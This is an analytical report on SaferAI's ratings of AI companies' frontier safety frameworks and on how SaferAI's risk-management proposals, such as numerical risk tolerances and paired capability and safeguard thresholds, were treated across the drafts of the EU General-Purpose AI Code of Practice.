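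A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score highest on governance, at 75%. The typical company scores only 20% in that area, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. On risk analysis and evaluation, adopting every best practice would bring a company to only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

None of the twelve companies SaferAI rated expressed its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Nine scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

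All twelve companies also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. This is harder to excuse than the missing risk estimates, because the promise requires no new science.

### How one criterion becomes part of a score

Scorers choose from seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The levels are closer together at the ends because SaferAI thought it important to distinguish no mention from a bare mention. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

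Under criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, SaferAI assesses whether a company has defined a risk tolerance for every risk, at least in words. According to the checklist in the paper's appendix, the company should clearly state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, and can describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

- Meta scored 75%, the highest, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
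- xAI scored 50%. It gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but nothing for loss of control.
- Google DeepMind scored 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and declined to set criteria for accepting the risk from misaligned models.

Meta's score looks generous because a list of outcomes to prevent doesn't specify how likely the company will allow them to become. Campos criticised company policies for this omission in 2023. Two neighbouring criteria cover it, and Meta scored 10% on the one that requires probabilities and 0% on the one that requires a fully numerical risk tolerance.

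Weights apply at every level. Criterion 2.1.1.1 makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance. That score counts for 80% of the section on setting one, which counts for 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the overall score is therefore

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 2.3%,

and Meta's 75% on it contributed about 1.75 points to its total of 21.

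Some criteria work differently because a company can reach the same goal in more than one way. For instance, if outside experts verify a company's security measures, a high score for that verification can replace a lower score for the company's own description and evidence.

SaferAI chose the weights by its own judgment of what matters, and some of the results are odd. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* had called risk tolerance and analysis "the most important part" of the framework, but the later ratings give it the same weight as each of the other three dimensions. Covering the main risks in the literature is worth 5% of the total, and a company can get another 5% by justifying any omissions or having none. A thorough list of risks can therefore add more to a company's score than a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short, which is worth 3.25%.

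### Comparing the rounds

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Paper as revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The 2024 figure for Meta comes from TIME. The one for Google DeepMind is derived from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which put Google DeepMind's first score at twice Meta's.

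SaferAI changed the documents it read, the criteria and the scale between the two rounds, although Semafor described them as the same analysis. The fall in Anthropic's score from 44% to 35% therefore does not measure how much its policy deteriorated. Part of the fall reflected a real change. About a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it weakened its commitment to protect such models against theft by insiders, which Campos called "very bad process". SaferAI told TIME that the more detailed method also accounted for some of the differences.

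Governance is Anthropic's best dimension, so adding it can't explain the company's fall. Averaged over only the three dimensions that SaferAI also used in 2024, Anthropic's score in the revised paper drops to 29%, and Google DeepMind and Meta tie at 23%. Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind therefore depends on governance, where both do badly. Google DeepMind probably also lost points when SaferAI stopped counting published research.

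xAI's rise from zero is easier to interpret, since it had published almost nothing in 2024 and had a draft framework by 2025. Its later fall from 18% to 16% also has a likely cause. The draft, from February 2025, promised that outsiders would test xAI's safeguards, but the final version in August dropped the promise and used "may" in many places where the draft had "would".

The July 2025 scores are broadly comparable with those in the paper because both use the 65 criteria, but small differences mean little. Anthropic scored 35% in the paper's first version and 34% in the revision for the same policy, and the peer ceiling moved from 52% to 54%. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The revised paper does not score the third version.

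### Promises and conduct

Since July 2025, the ratings have measured what companies promise in one kind of document, not whether they keep these promises or what they do without announcing it. Anthropic, for example, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but scored zero for identifying unknown risks because its policy did not commit it to continuing this work.

The ratings can also overstate what a company does in practice. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results. SaferAI still gave the framework 75% for reporting risks to the public.

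A third limitation is that the scores barely measure the quality of the processes a company promises. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also earn credit for using outside auditors even if they lack expertise or independence.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits, but reply that companies should document the listed practices publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is reasonable if outsiders are supposed to hold companies to their frameworks, but less persuasive if a framework is mainly a working document in which a company tries out ideas. They concede that flexible language may suit a working document.

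Companies also have a legal reason to promise less. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to write "may" instead of "will" in its framework, which would lower its SaferAI rating even if its conduct stayed the same.

The paper does not rate companies that have not published a framework. Mistral AI was rated "very weak" in 2024 but is absent from the paper because it had not published the framework it promised at an international AI summit in Seoul that year. Five other companies are absent for the same reason. The 2024 method, by contrast, gave xAI a zero for publishing so little.

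### Who scored, and by whose standard

One SaferAI researcher drafted the scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another drafted those for governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. Nobody rescored a framework without seeing the first scores, so the process doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

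A different judgement on one criterion can change the order of closely ranked companies. Raising Google DeepMind's score for publishing its risk models by one level, from 25% to 50%, would add a point to its total and roughly eliminate Meta's lead. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is large enough to remain after many such changes. The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high, since taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion also tends to select the most generous judgements.

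Readers can look for mistakes in SaferAI's ratings because it publishes its reasons for every score. These reasons and its suggestions for improvement total more than 100,000 words. They contain at least one inconsistency. SaferAI praises Google DeepMind in the paper's summary for naming three councils that take part in risk decisions, but elsewhere criticises the company for removing these names from the version under review.

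The choice of standard matters more than errors of this kind. SaferAI wrote the framework, derived the criteria from it, set the weights and gave the scores. A company that manages risk differently can expect a low score however well its approach works. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say it does not describe what the industry can currently achieve. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore measures how closely its policy matches SaferAI's ideal, not what share of its risks it manages.

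Other assessors have ranked the companies differently from SaferAI. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, gave Google DeepMind a C minus and Meta a D in an index published on the same day as SaferAI's second round. Both considered more than frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues argue that the assessments complement one another.

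All of these assessors found serious shortcomings, and Semafor noted that the Future of Life Institute's results were in line with SaferAI's. But the two assessments were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the material behind its index, contains SaferAI's governance criteria, with the same numbering and weights, along with a score for each company.

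### G42

SaferAI's work for G42 creates a more direct conflict of interest, even though Stelling and colleagues disclose the work several times. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and it also designed the test and scored the framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, but the detailed scores suggest that it did not simply reward its own work. G42 did best on governance, where it came second to Anthropic. G42 alone had a formal risk committee of senior managers, which earned it 90%, and it promised yearly external audits. But it scored zero for defining a risk tolerance in numbers, as did most of the others. It also had no plan for assurance processes, which provide evidence that a dangerous model won't cause harm. The framework therefore lacks what SaferAI considers most important, though SaferAI may have asked for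 a numerical tolerance and failed to get one.

G42's scores also raise the peer ceiling by about 1.5 points under the paper's weights, because G42 alone has the top score on three criteria: the risk committee, external audits and its description of how secure models should be at each level of capability. With the next-best company's score on each of these criteria, the ceiling would still be above 52%, so the main finding does not depend on G42.

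### What the ratings could have contributed to the Code

Only the October 2024 ratings came early enough to influence the Code. They were published two weeks after the public consultation closed, so responses to it could not have cited them. But they were available to the chairs before the first draft, and participants could cite them in comments on all three drafts.

At least one chair, Yoshua Bengio, knew about SaferAI's ratings before the first draft. He led the working group on technical mitigation and had endorsed the ratings when they came out, writing of AI companies, "We can't let them grade their own homework." The endorsement shows that he supported outside assessment, but not that he took any measure from SaferAI's work. A different group dealt with risk assessment, including the risk tolerances that SaferAI had found most lacking.

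The ratings were also more useful for showing that rules were needed than for drafting them. SaferAI could tell the chairs that no leading company had set a numerical risk tolerance, but a chair might conclude either that the Code should require one or that companies could not yet produce one. SaferAI's proposals were in the framework, and the first round of ratings did not cover governance. Only a draft or submission that cites the ratings, or a chair's recollection, could show that they influenced the Code. SaferAI's comparison of company practice with the third draft was separate from the ratings.

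The second round of ratings came out a week after the Code's final text, too late to influence it. Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from SaferAI's framework. They note that some of these criteria resemble provisions of the Code, but leave a systematic comparison to future work. A company's percentage score therefore does not estimate its compliance with the Code, although MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described SaferAI as scoring developers against texts that included the Code.

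## What SaferAI put into the drafting process

SaferAI took part in drafting the Code, but neither SaferAI nor the Commission appears to have published any comments SaferAI submitted. The public record consists mostly of brief statements by SaferAI staff. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, says he contributed on risk governance as a member of a working group. Henry Papadatos, the managing director, disclosed at the end of his July 2025 article in AI Frontiers that he had given feedback through a public process with more than 1,400 stakeholders. In these statements, neither man names a measure he commented on or a change he asked for.

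In his grant write-up on Manifund, Adam Gleave also mentions SaferAI's "involvement" in the Code without giving details. He names an adviser, Cornelia Kutterer, who used to run Microsoft's EU government affairs.

### The 2024 consultation

The consultation of summer 2024 was the best opportunity to shape the first draft, because the chairs had not yet written anything. The AI Office said in its questionnaire that it would develop the first draft from the submissions. It asked about systemic risk under four headings: risk taxonomy, risk identification and assessment, technical mitigation, and internal risk management and governance. Respondents could also upload one document of their own. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, reproduced the questionnaire in its published response.

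No public document confirms that SaferAI responded. It probably did, since these headings closely match its interests and it had campaigned for an open process.

The Commission had told respondents it might publish their contributions, and researchers have since tried to obtain them through AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions. In January 2025 the legal scholar Michael Veale asked for every response (*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*). He later narrowed his request to 15 documents: about 11 from public authorities, one from a model provider, and those of DIGITALEUROPE, Bruegel and the Centre for Data Innovation. SaferAI was not on that list. The Commission sent files, but Veale complained that it had left out attachments that often contained the whole substance of a response. He filed a formal appeal in September 2025.

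Robert Gorwa, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, also requested all the responses. Another request on AsktheEU was for the names of the organisations and experts who took part in each drafting round. Those names could confirm when SaferAI participated, but finding out what it wanted would require the submissions.

### Comments on the drafts

Participants sent written comments on each draft through a survey. The European Commission's first survey offered four answers for each measure: remove it, edit it substantially, edit it lightly, or leave it close to how it was. Respondents could also explain their rating, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator to track whether a company was carrying out the measure.

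Participants had little room to explain their views on systemic risk. Each answer about transparency or copyright could run to 2,000 characters, but answers on the taxonomy of systemic risks and on identifying risks were limited to 500. That allowed about 80 words per answer, or 250 for all three answers on a measure. SaferAI's argument that a company should derive its capability and safeguard thresholds from a risk tolerance would be hard to make in that space. A participant with an argument like that needed to attach a document.

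The Commission promised to keep the responses confidential. Each organisation had one contact person who collected its representatives' views, so Murray's and Papadatos's comments on the first draft may have reached the chairs together, under SaferAI's name.

The AI Office has not released SaferAI's comments because of confidentiality, but other participants published theirs. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) put its comments on the first draft online. It complained that the taxonomy neglected documented risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". SaferAI works mainly on severe risks of this uncertain kind, so civil society groups gave the chairs differing views. Partnership on AI also described its involvement publicly, in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. SaferAI has no comparable public account of what it asked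 for.

A measure's absence from the second draft is weak evidence that nobody had asked for it. The second draft came out three weeks after comments on the first had closed. The chairs wrote in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that, because of the short interval, they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and refining their approach. Someone who proposed an entirely new measure in November 2024 might therefore have had to wait until the third draft in March to see any result.

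### Working groups and workshops

Murray says he worked on risk governance, which belonged to group 4. SaferAI published the governance part of its framework too late for the first two drafts, but Murray could have raised the same ideas earlier in a working group meeting or in written comments. No public record shows whether he did.

Papadatos's figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders is higher than the roughly 1,000 that the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports for the working groups and provider workshops. He may have added the 427 responses to the 2024 consultation. On either count, SaferAI was one of many participants, although few of the others specialised in risk management.

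Campos said in his August 2025 talk that there were more than ten separate workshops for model providers. According to the European Commission, the chairs also planned extra workshops in the last round for civil society organisations and for businesses that build on general-purpose models. SaferAI could have argued at greater length in these than in a survey, but it is not known whether it attended. Campos described the process at some length in his talk but did not mention anything SaferAI had submitted.

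### The 2025 consultation on the guidelines

The Commission ran a separate consultation in spring 2025 on its own guidelines for general-purpose models, which it announced in *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025). No SaferAI response to it appears to be public either.

This gap matters less because a SaferAI response on the guidelines would probably have contained little about risk tolerances or internal auditors. The guidelines clarify whom the rules cover, for example when a company counts as a provider and what happens when one firm modifies another's model. The Code deals with how providers should manage risk once the rules apply to them.

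### Work on technical standards

SaferAI was also helping to write technical standards while the chairs drafted the Code. James Gealy, its head of standards, co-leads the project for a European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits an international specification on benchmarking and red teaming large language models. His OECD profile, *James Gealy*, describes fifteen years in the American and European space industries. Campos is also a technical expert on the European and international standards bodies, according to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*.

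No public evidence shows that any of this work contributed to the Code. The European risk management standard was still under development, and it mainly supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are separate from the rules the Code covers. The standards work gave SaferAI's staff practice in turning risk management into requirements, which would have helped them comment on a draft.

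### What can stand in for the missing comments

Without SaferAI's submissions, the best evidence of what it wanted is what it published at the time. Its framework and its post on quantitative risk management show which methods it favoured before and during the drafting. Papadatos's article and Campos's talk show what its staff thought of the final text, but both came after the Code was published, when it was easy to praise the provisions that had survived the drafting.

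None of these documents is a submission, so they don't establish what SaferAI asked for during drafting. An organisation may ask regulators for less than its ideal because it thinks the ideal has no chance, or may use its limited space to defend a measure that companies want removed. For example, SaferAI calls in its framework for a risk tolerance expressed in numbers where possible, but it may not have asked the chairs to require one.

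### The April 2025 comparison with industry practice

SaferAI staff responded publicly to the third draft in one document, a study that compared it with AI companies' existing practices. Lily Stelling and Campos wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) with Mick Yang, Rokas Gipiškis and other researchers. It appeared in April, after written comments on the draft closed on 30 March but while the chairs were still working on the final text.

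For each measure in the draft's 16 commitments on safety and security, the researchers collected relevant passages from companies' public documents, including frontier safety frameworks and model cards. They covered more than a dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

They cautioned that a matching passage did not mean a company complied with the law, and they took no position on what the Code or the companies' policies ought to contain. The study was meant to inform the discussion between regulators and providers by showing which measures had a precedent.

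The study was nonetheless useful to anyone defending the draft. Companies could object that the rules were untested or impossible to follow, and by July, according to AI Frontiers, 46 chief executives had signed a letter asking for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. If five companies had already described something like a measure in their own documents, it was harder to call that measure unrealistic. A regulator could then present much of the Code as extending some companies' existing good practice to the rest of the industry.

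Campos made this case himself in his talk, saying that companies had been "cherry picking" practices, so none was better than the others on every point. For instance, one covered cyberattacks and another covered persuasion. He expected the Code to make companies adopt one another's better practices, and hoped it would also raise standards at those doing very little.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the research group METR in March 2025, gives an idea of how common the main practices were. It checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. METR chose the elements from policies it had studied earlier, not from the Code, so its figures are separate from the April study's results.

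| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | Cohere |
| Internal or external accountability | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
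| Conditions for halting development | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Five companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, which is a client of SaferAI. Practices that could prevent a release were less common. All twelve companies said how they would update their policies, but only seven set conditions for stopping development.

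### Why a precedent is not enough

Counts like these overstate agreement because they record whether a policy mentions a practice, not how firmly the company commits to it. METR credited xAI with capability thresholds based on a draft describing thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to improve safety. METR found some form of accountability in ten of the twelve policies, yet SaferAI later gave most of the same companies low scores for governance. The April study has the same weakness, since a passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall well short of it.

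A company may also promise more in its policy than it can do. Campos suspected that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to protect against theft by insiders partly because this proved harder than the company expected. Anyone listing precedents before that change could have cited Anthropic's promise as evidence that such security was practical.

A practice that works well at one company may not suit another. A large developer can afford a permanent team of testers, whereas a small one may have to hire outsiders at short notice. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter what users ask, but one that lets anyone download the weights loses that control. METR noted that Cohere's policy concentrates on risks to its business customers, so Cohere would have to build much of a programme on catastrophic risk from scratch. The cost of the measures also adds up, so if five companies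 each follow a different fifth of a code, that does not show that one company can follow all of it.

The precedents still have value. If a rival has carried out a measure for a year, a company that calls it impossible should at least explain how its own case differs. The evidence is stronger when several companies of different sizes have adopted the same practice, and stronger still when they have published results. There can also be good reason to require a practice that companies already follow voluntarily, since they could otherwise drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

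The argument from precedent gave the least support to the proposals SaferAI cared about most. Campos said in his talk that Meta was almost the only company that publicly described the scenarios it worried about. He said no company published estimates of how likely its models were to cause serious harm, though he believed some made them internally. To require risk estimates, the chairs had to rely on grounds other than company precedent, such as the practice of other industries or the AI Act's reference to the severity and probability of risks.

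## Proposals on measuring and limiting risk, traced through the drafts

Six of SaferAI's proposals concern how a company measures and limits risk. Under these proposals, a company would look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, write down how each could lead to harm, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. It would also set a limit on risk in advance, match each threshold for dangerous capabilities with a standard for safeguards, and hold back any model whose risk exceeds the limit. The final Code contains all six proposals in some form, and three of them in substance.

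The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covered most of these ideas in a few sentences each and listed questions the chairs had not settled. In the next two drafts, the chairs added notes explaining many of their changes. The final Safety and Security chapter, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has no such notes, so the reasons for the last changes mostly have to be inferred.

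### How the final text works

The process starts with the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company explains how it will assess risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them. While developing a model, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as a certain amount of training computation. If the results are worrying, it may have to look more closely. Before releasing the model, it must in any case complete a full assessment, which has four steps:

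1. Identify. The company lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which are systemic. It adds four risks that the Code makes compulsory, and develops scenarios for every risk on the list.
2. Analyse. It gathers general evidence, such as incident records and expert opinion, and tests the model. It then works out how each harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity.
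3. Decide. It compares the results with the criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin.
4. Mitigate. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, and returns to step 1.

The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

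To see how the steps fit together, suppose that a company's framework has two tiers for cyberattacks. At the lower tier a model makes a skilled hacker faster, and at the higher tier it can break into a corporate network by itself. Testers place a new model at the lower tier, where the framework allows release as long as a filter blocks dangerous requests. But they also find an easy way past the filter, so the company improves it, tests it again and repeats the assessment before deciding whether to release the model.

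The safety margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people bypassing the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues did not specify how large the margin should be. Only a very wide one would have covered the fivefold error in the earlier illustration.

The company keeps monitoring the model after release. It must update its Model Report if the reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. In the first two drafts, the chairs also wanted a reassessment every six months. They removed the fixed cycle from the third draft to avoid unnecessary work, then brought back a six-month rule for Model Reports.

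### The six verdicts

| Proposal | First draft | Final Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended risk identification | "strive to identify new risks", for example with outside testers | "open-ended testing" when evaluating each risk | Weakened |
| Written risk models | Identify the "pathways" to each risk | "conduct systemic risk modelling" and report the results | Taken up |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Identify the "probability" of each pathway | "estimate the probability and severity of harm" | Taken up, with numbers optional |
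| Acceptable risk set in advance | A tier considered "intolerable" without safeguards | The company's own "acceptance criteria" | Weakened |
| Thresholds that pair capability with safeguards | A "mapping" from tiers or indicators to safeguards | A "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier | Weakened |
| No deployment while risk is unacceptable | Stated conditions for stopping, with a cost-benefit exception | "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Taken up |

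### Looking for risks and modelling them

The first draft called for "significant amounts" of exploratory work, such as open-ended red teaming by qualified outsiders, to find new risks and study known ones. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept this purpose but required the work only "when necessary" to assess or reduce risk effectively.

The final text requires open-ended testing, but as part of evaluating risks that the company has already identified. This suits SaferAI's example of long context, where the risk, a biological weapon, is familiar and only the route to it is new. Discovering an entirely new kind of danger would be outside the test's stated purpose, although the company would have to consider the finding the next time it compiled its list of risks. The clause no longer mentions outside testers, whom the Code covers separately.

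The Code requires a company to describe how it identified risks and to justify the ones it found, but it does not require the written reason for each omission that SaferAI had wanted.

The requirements for risk modelling became stricter between the drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed it as one suitable method for finding pathways to harm, defined as series of connected events, conditions or factors. The third draft required at least one scenario for each risk, but the chairs noted that risk modelling was useful, not mandatory. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues made it mandatory for every identified risk. Companies must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept, so a company can't defend a crude risk model by showing that its competitors do no better. It must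 also describe the results in its Model Report, so the AI Office can check the reasoning.

### Estimates in numbers or in words

The first draft mentioned the probability of each pathway but had no separate rule on estimating risk. The second draft added one, which allowed estimates in either numbers or words. The chairs came closest to SaferAI's position in the third draft. They wanted numerical estimates "where possible and appropriate" and, for a selected group of risks, wanted companies to make best efforts to use quantitative indicators. These indicators would have given early warning that a model was approaching a higher tier, much as SaferAI's key risk indicators do.

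The final text requires an estimate of both probability and severity for every identified risk, which is clearer than anything in the drafts. But it drops the earlier preference for numbers. Estimates may be quantitative, qualitative or semi-quantitative (usually rough judgements placed on a scale, such as 1 to 5). Its examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

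A third example combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Campos had already criticised the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's policy as vague. The AI Office could ask a company what it meant by the word, but the format alone doesn't require the company to define it.

There is a reasonable case for allowing verbal estimates, since an invented percentage may mislead more than an honest "unlikely", and SaferAI acknowledges the limits of current methods. The code still requires an "adequate" format and a state-of-the-art method, so verbal estimates could become harder to defend as numerical methods improve. The verdict is "taken up" because companies must now estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, although the numerical estimates SaferAI prefers are only optional.

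### From an intolerable tier to the company's own criteria

The first draft required each company to define at least one tier at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. The chairs then asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. In the second draft, they changed "intolerable" to "unacceptable" and wanted the tiers to be on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. A common scale would have let the AI Office see which companies accepted more risk than others.

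The chairs removed the common scale from the third draft. They explained that it contradicted the freedom they were giving companies to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers optional for risks outside the selected group, after participants said that tiers might not suit every risk.

Under the third draft, a company could define a tier entirely by the expected harm or by a numerical estimate of risk. The final text requires tiers based on capabilities, though a company may add risk estimates. The company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached, but it no longer has to label any tier unacceptable. It also no longer has to explain how each tier relates to a harmful outcome, such as by describing a scenario. Instead, it must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

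These changes brought the Code closer to the companies' existing frontier safety frameworks. A company can still avoid stating how much risk of harm it accepts.

The deadline for setting the criteria also moved later. The second draft required companies to have a framework before the final training run, the stage at which SaferAI wanted them to choose their thresholds. Under the final text, a company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A company that notifies the Commission during training can therefore finish its framework after training has begun. It still has to set its criteria before release, so the final text weakens SaferAI's proposal rather than dropping it.

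### Who should set the limit?

SaferAI wants regulators to set the limits eventually, but the Code leaves them to companies, which have a commercial interest in generous ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies are worried about a cyberattack that would cause $500 million in damage. One accepts a 1% chance of the attack each year, an expected loss of $5 million. The other accepts a 10% chance, an expected loss of $50 million. Both could define measurable capability tiers and write a justification. The AI Office might find the second company's reasoning poor, but the Code sets no numerical limit that the AI Office could use to show that 10% is too high. If both companies described the risk as "moderate", the AI Office might not notice the difference.

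Separate limits also leave nobody responsible for the total. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of such an attack, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one attack in a year is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Every company could stay within its limit while the public faced almost ten times the risk that any one company had accepted. The Code's rule on overall risk doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the risks from a company's own model.

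One argument for letting companies set their own limits is that too little was known to set common ones. In November 2024 the chairs asked whether a standard for risk tiers was emerging, and by March 2025 they had given up on a common scale. Any limit they fixed that year could have been badly wrong, and companies might have treated it as permission to take risks up to that level. Papadatos has conceded that setting limits for every risk is still hard.

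The chairs also had a weak mandate to decide how much risk is tolerable, since the AI Act does not specify this. SaferAI argues that the public should decide democratically how many deaths or how much damage to accept. If so, nine appointed drafters were the wrong people to make that decision.

This defence explains why the Code has no common limit, but not why companies can keep their own limits vague. The chairs could have adopted SaferAI's interim solution and required each company to choose and state the probability of harm it would accept.

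The AI Office may be able to close part of the gap. It receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can compare the companies' criteria. Companies must also interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so the office could limit their freedom without a new code by issuing guidance on what counts as a sufficient justification.

### Matching safeguards to capabilities

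SaferAI's paired thresholds resemble the first draft's principle that a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, guided by indicators. The draft required a "mapping" from each risk indicator or tier to the safeguards needed.

The more detailed third draft would have required a company to describe its safeguards as fully as the science allowed, explain how it would check that they worked, and state when they were likely to fail. One of the chairs' examples was a tier for models that could fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. A developer would need security at level 4 of the RAND scale before its model reached that tier, and the chairs noted that such security did not yet exist.

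Under the final text, the framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. The Model Report is more detailed, and in it the company describes a particular model's safeguards and their limitations. The company must also test how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them, but it doesn't have to decide beforehand what result would be good enough. SaferAI calls this passing mark the key control indicator threshold. Without it, a company under pressure to release a model can call a mediocre result sufficient.

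Protection against theft is a partial exception. Each company sets its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover insiders and outside attackers who are not working for a state. Samwald and colleagues define these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This common minimum replaced the third draft's minimum of level 3 on the RAND scale, and it does not apply to models less capable than one that anyone can download.

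### Stopping when the risk is too high

Under the first draft, companies had to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model. Even then, they could go ahead by improving the safeguards or presenting a cost-benefit analysis, so a company could have argued that a model's benefits justified a risk it had itself called intolerable.

In the third draft, a company was to compare a model's risk with its own criteria to "inform" its decision on whether to proceed. If the risk was unacceptable, it had to take "appropriate steps", one example of which was to "otherwise address" the risk. Under the much firmer final wording, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. The final wording makes no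 exception (a "white knight clause") for a company that fears less careful rivals.

The rule is only as strict as the company's criteria, which the company can change. The Code doesn't forbid a signatory from weakening its framework just before a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but the signatory would have to explain the change in writing and give the AI Office the new framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office could then object that the framework was no longer state of the art.

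### "Similarly safe" models

Some duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Murray has called this clause a possible loophole, while Campos has described it as a way to focus effort.

The second draft encouraged companies to test a model less deeply if most AI safety researchers would expect its risk profile to be very similar to an existing model's. In the third draft, the chairs narrowed this to models derived directly from one that had already passed the Code's whole process, such as a smaller version trained to imitate the original. They warned that too broad a definition could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

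The final text nevertheless broadened the definition in two ways. The new model no longer has to derive from the reference model. And the reference model doesn't need to have passed the Code's process if it was on the market before the chapter was published and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model still has to meet three conditions for each risk to which the company applies the clause:

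- The company foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for instance in safeguards or access to tools, that could materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange independent external testing for that risk or give outside evaluators access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report updates. It must still identify and analyse the risks, and explain in the Model Report why it can use the clause.

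Campos's description fits most ordinary cases. A company that releases a cheaper version of an existing model gains little from repeating every test, and a new flagship that clearly outscores its predecessor can't use that predecessor as its reference. The exception for older models also matters less as newer ones outperform them. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, welcomed the narrower version in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, because it avoided duplicated work.

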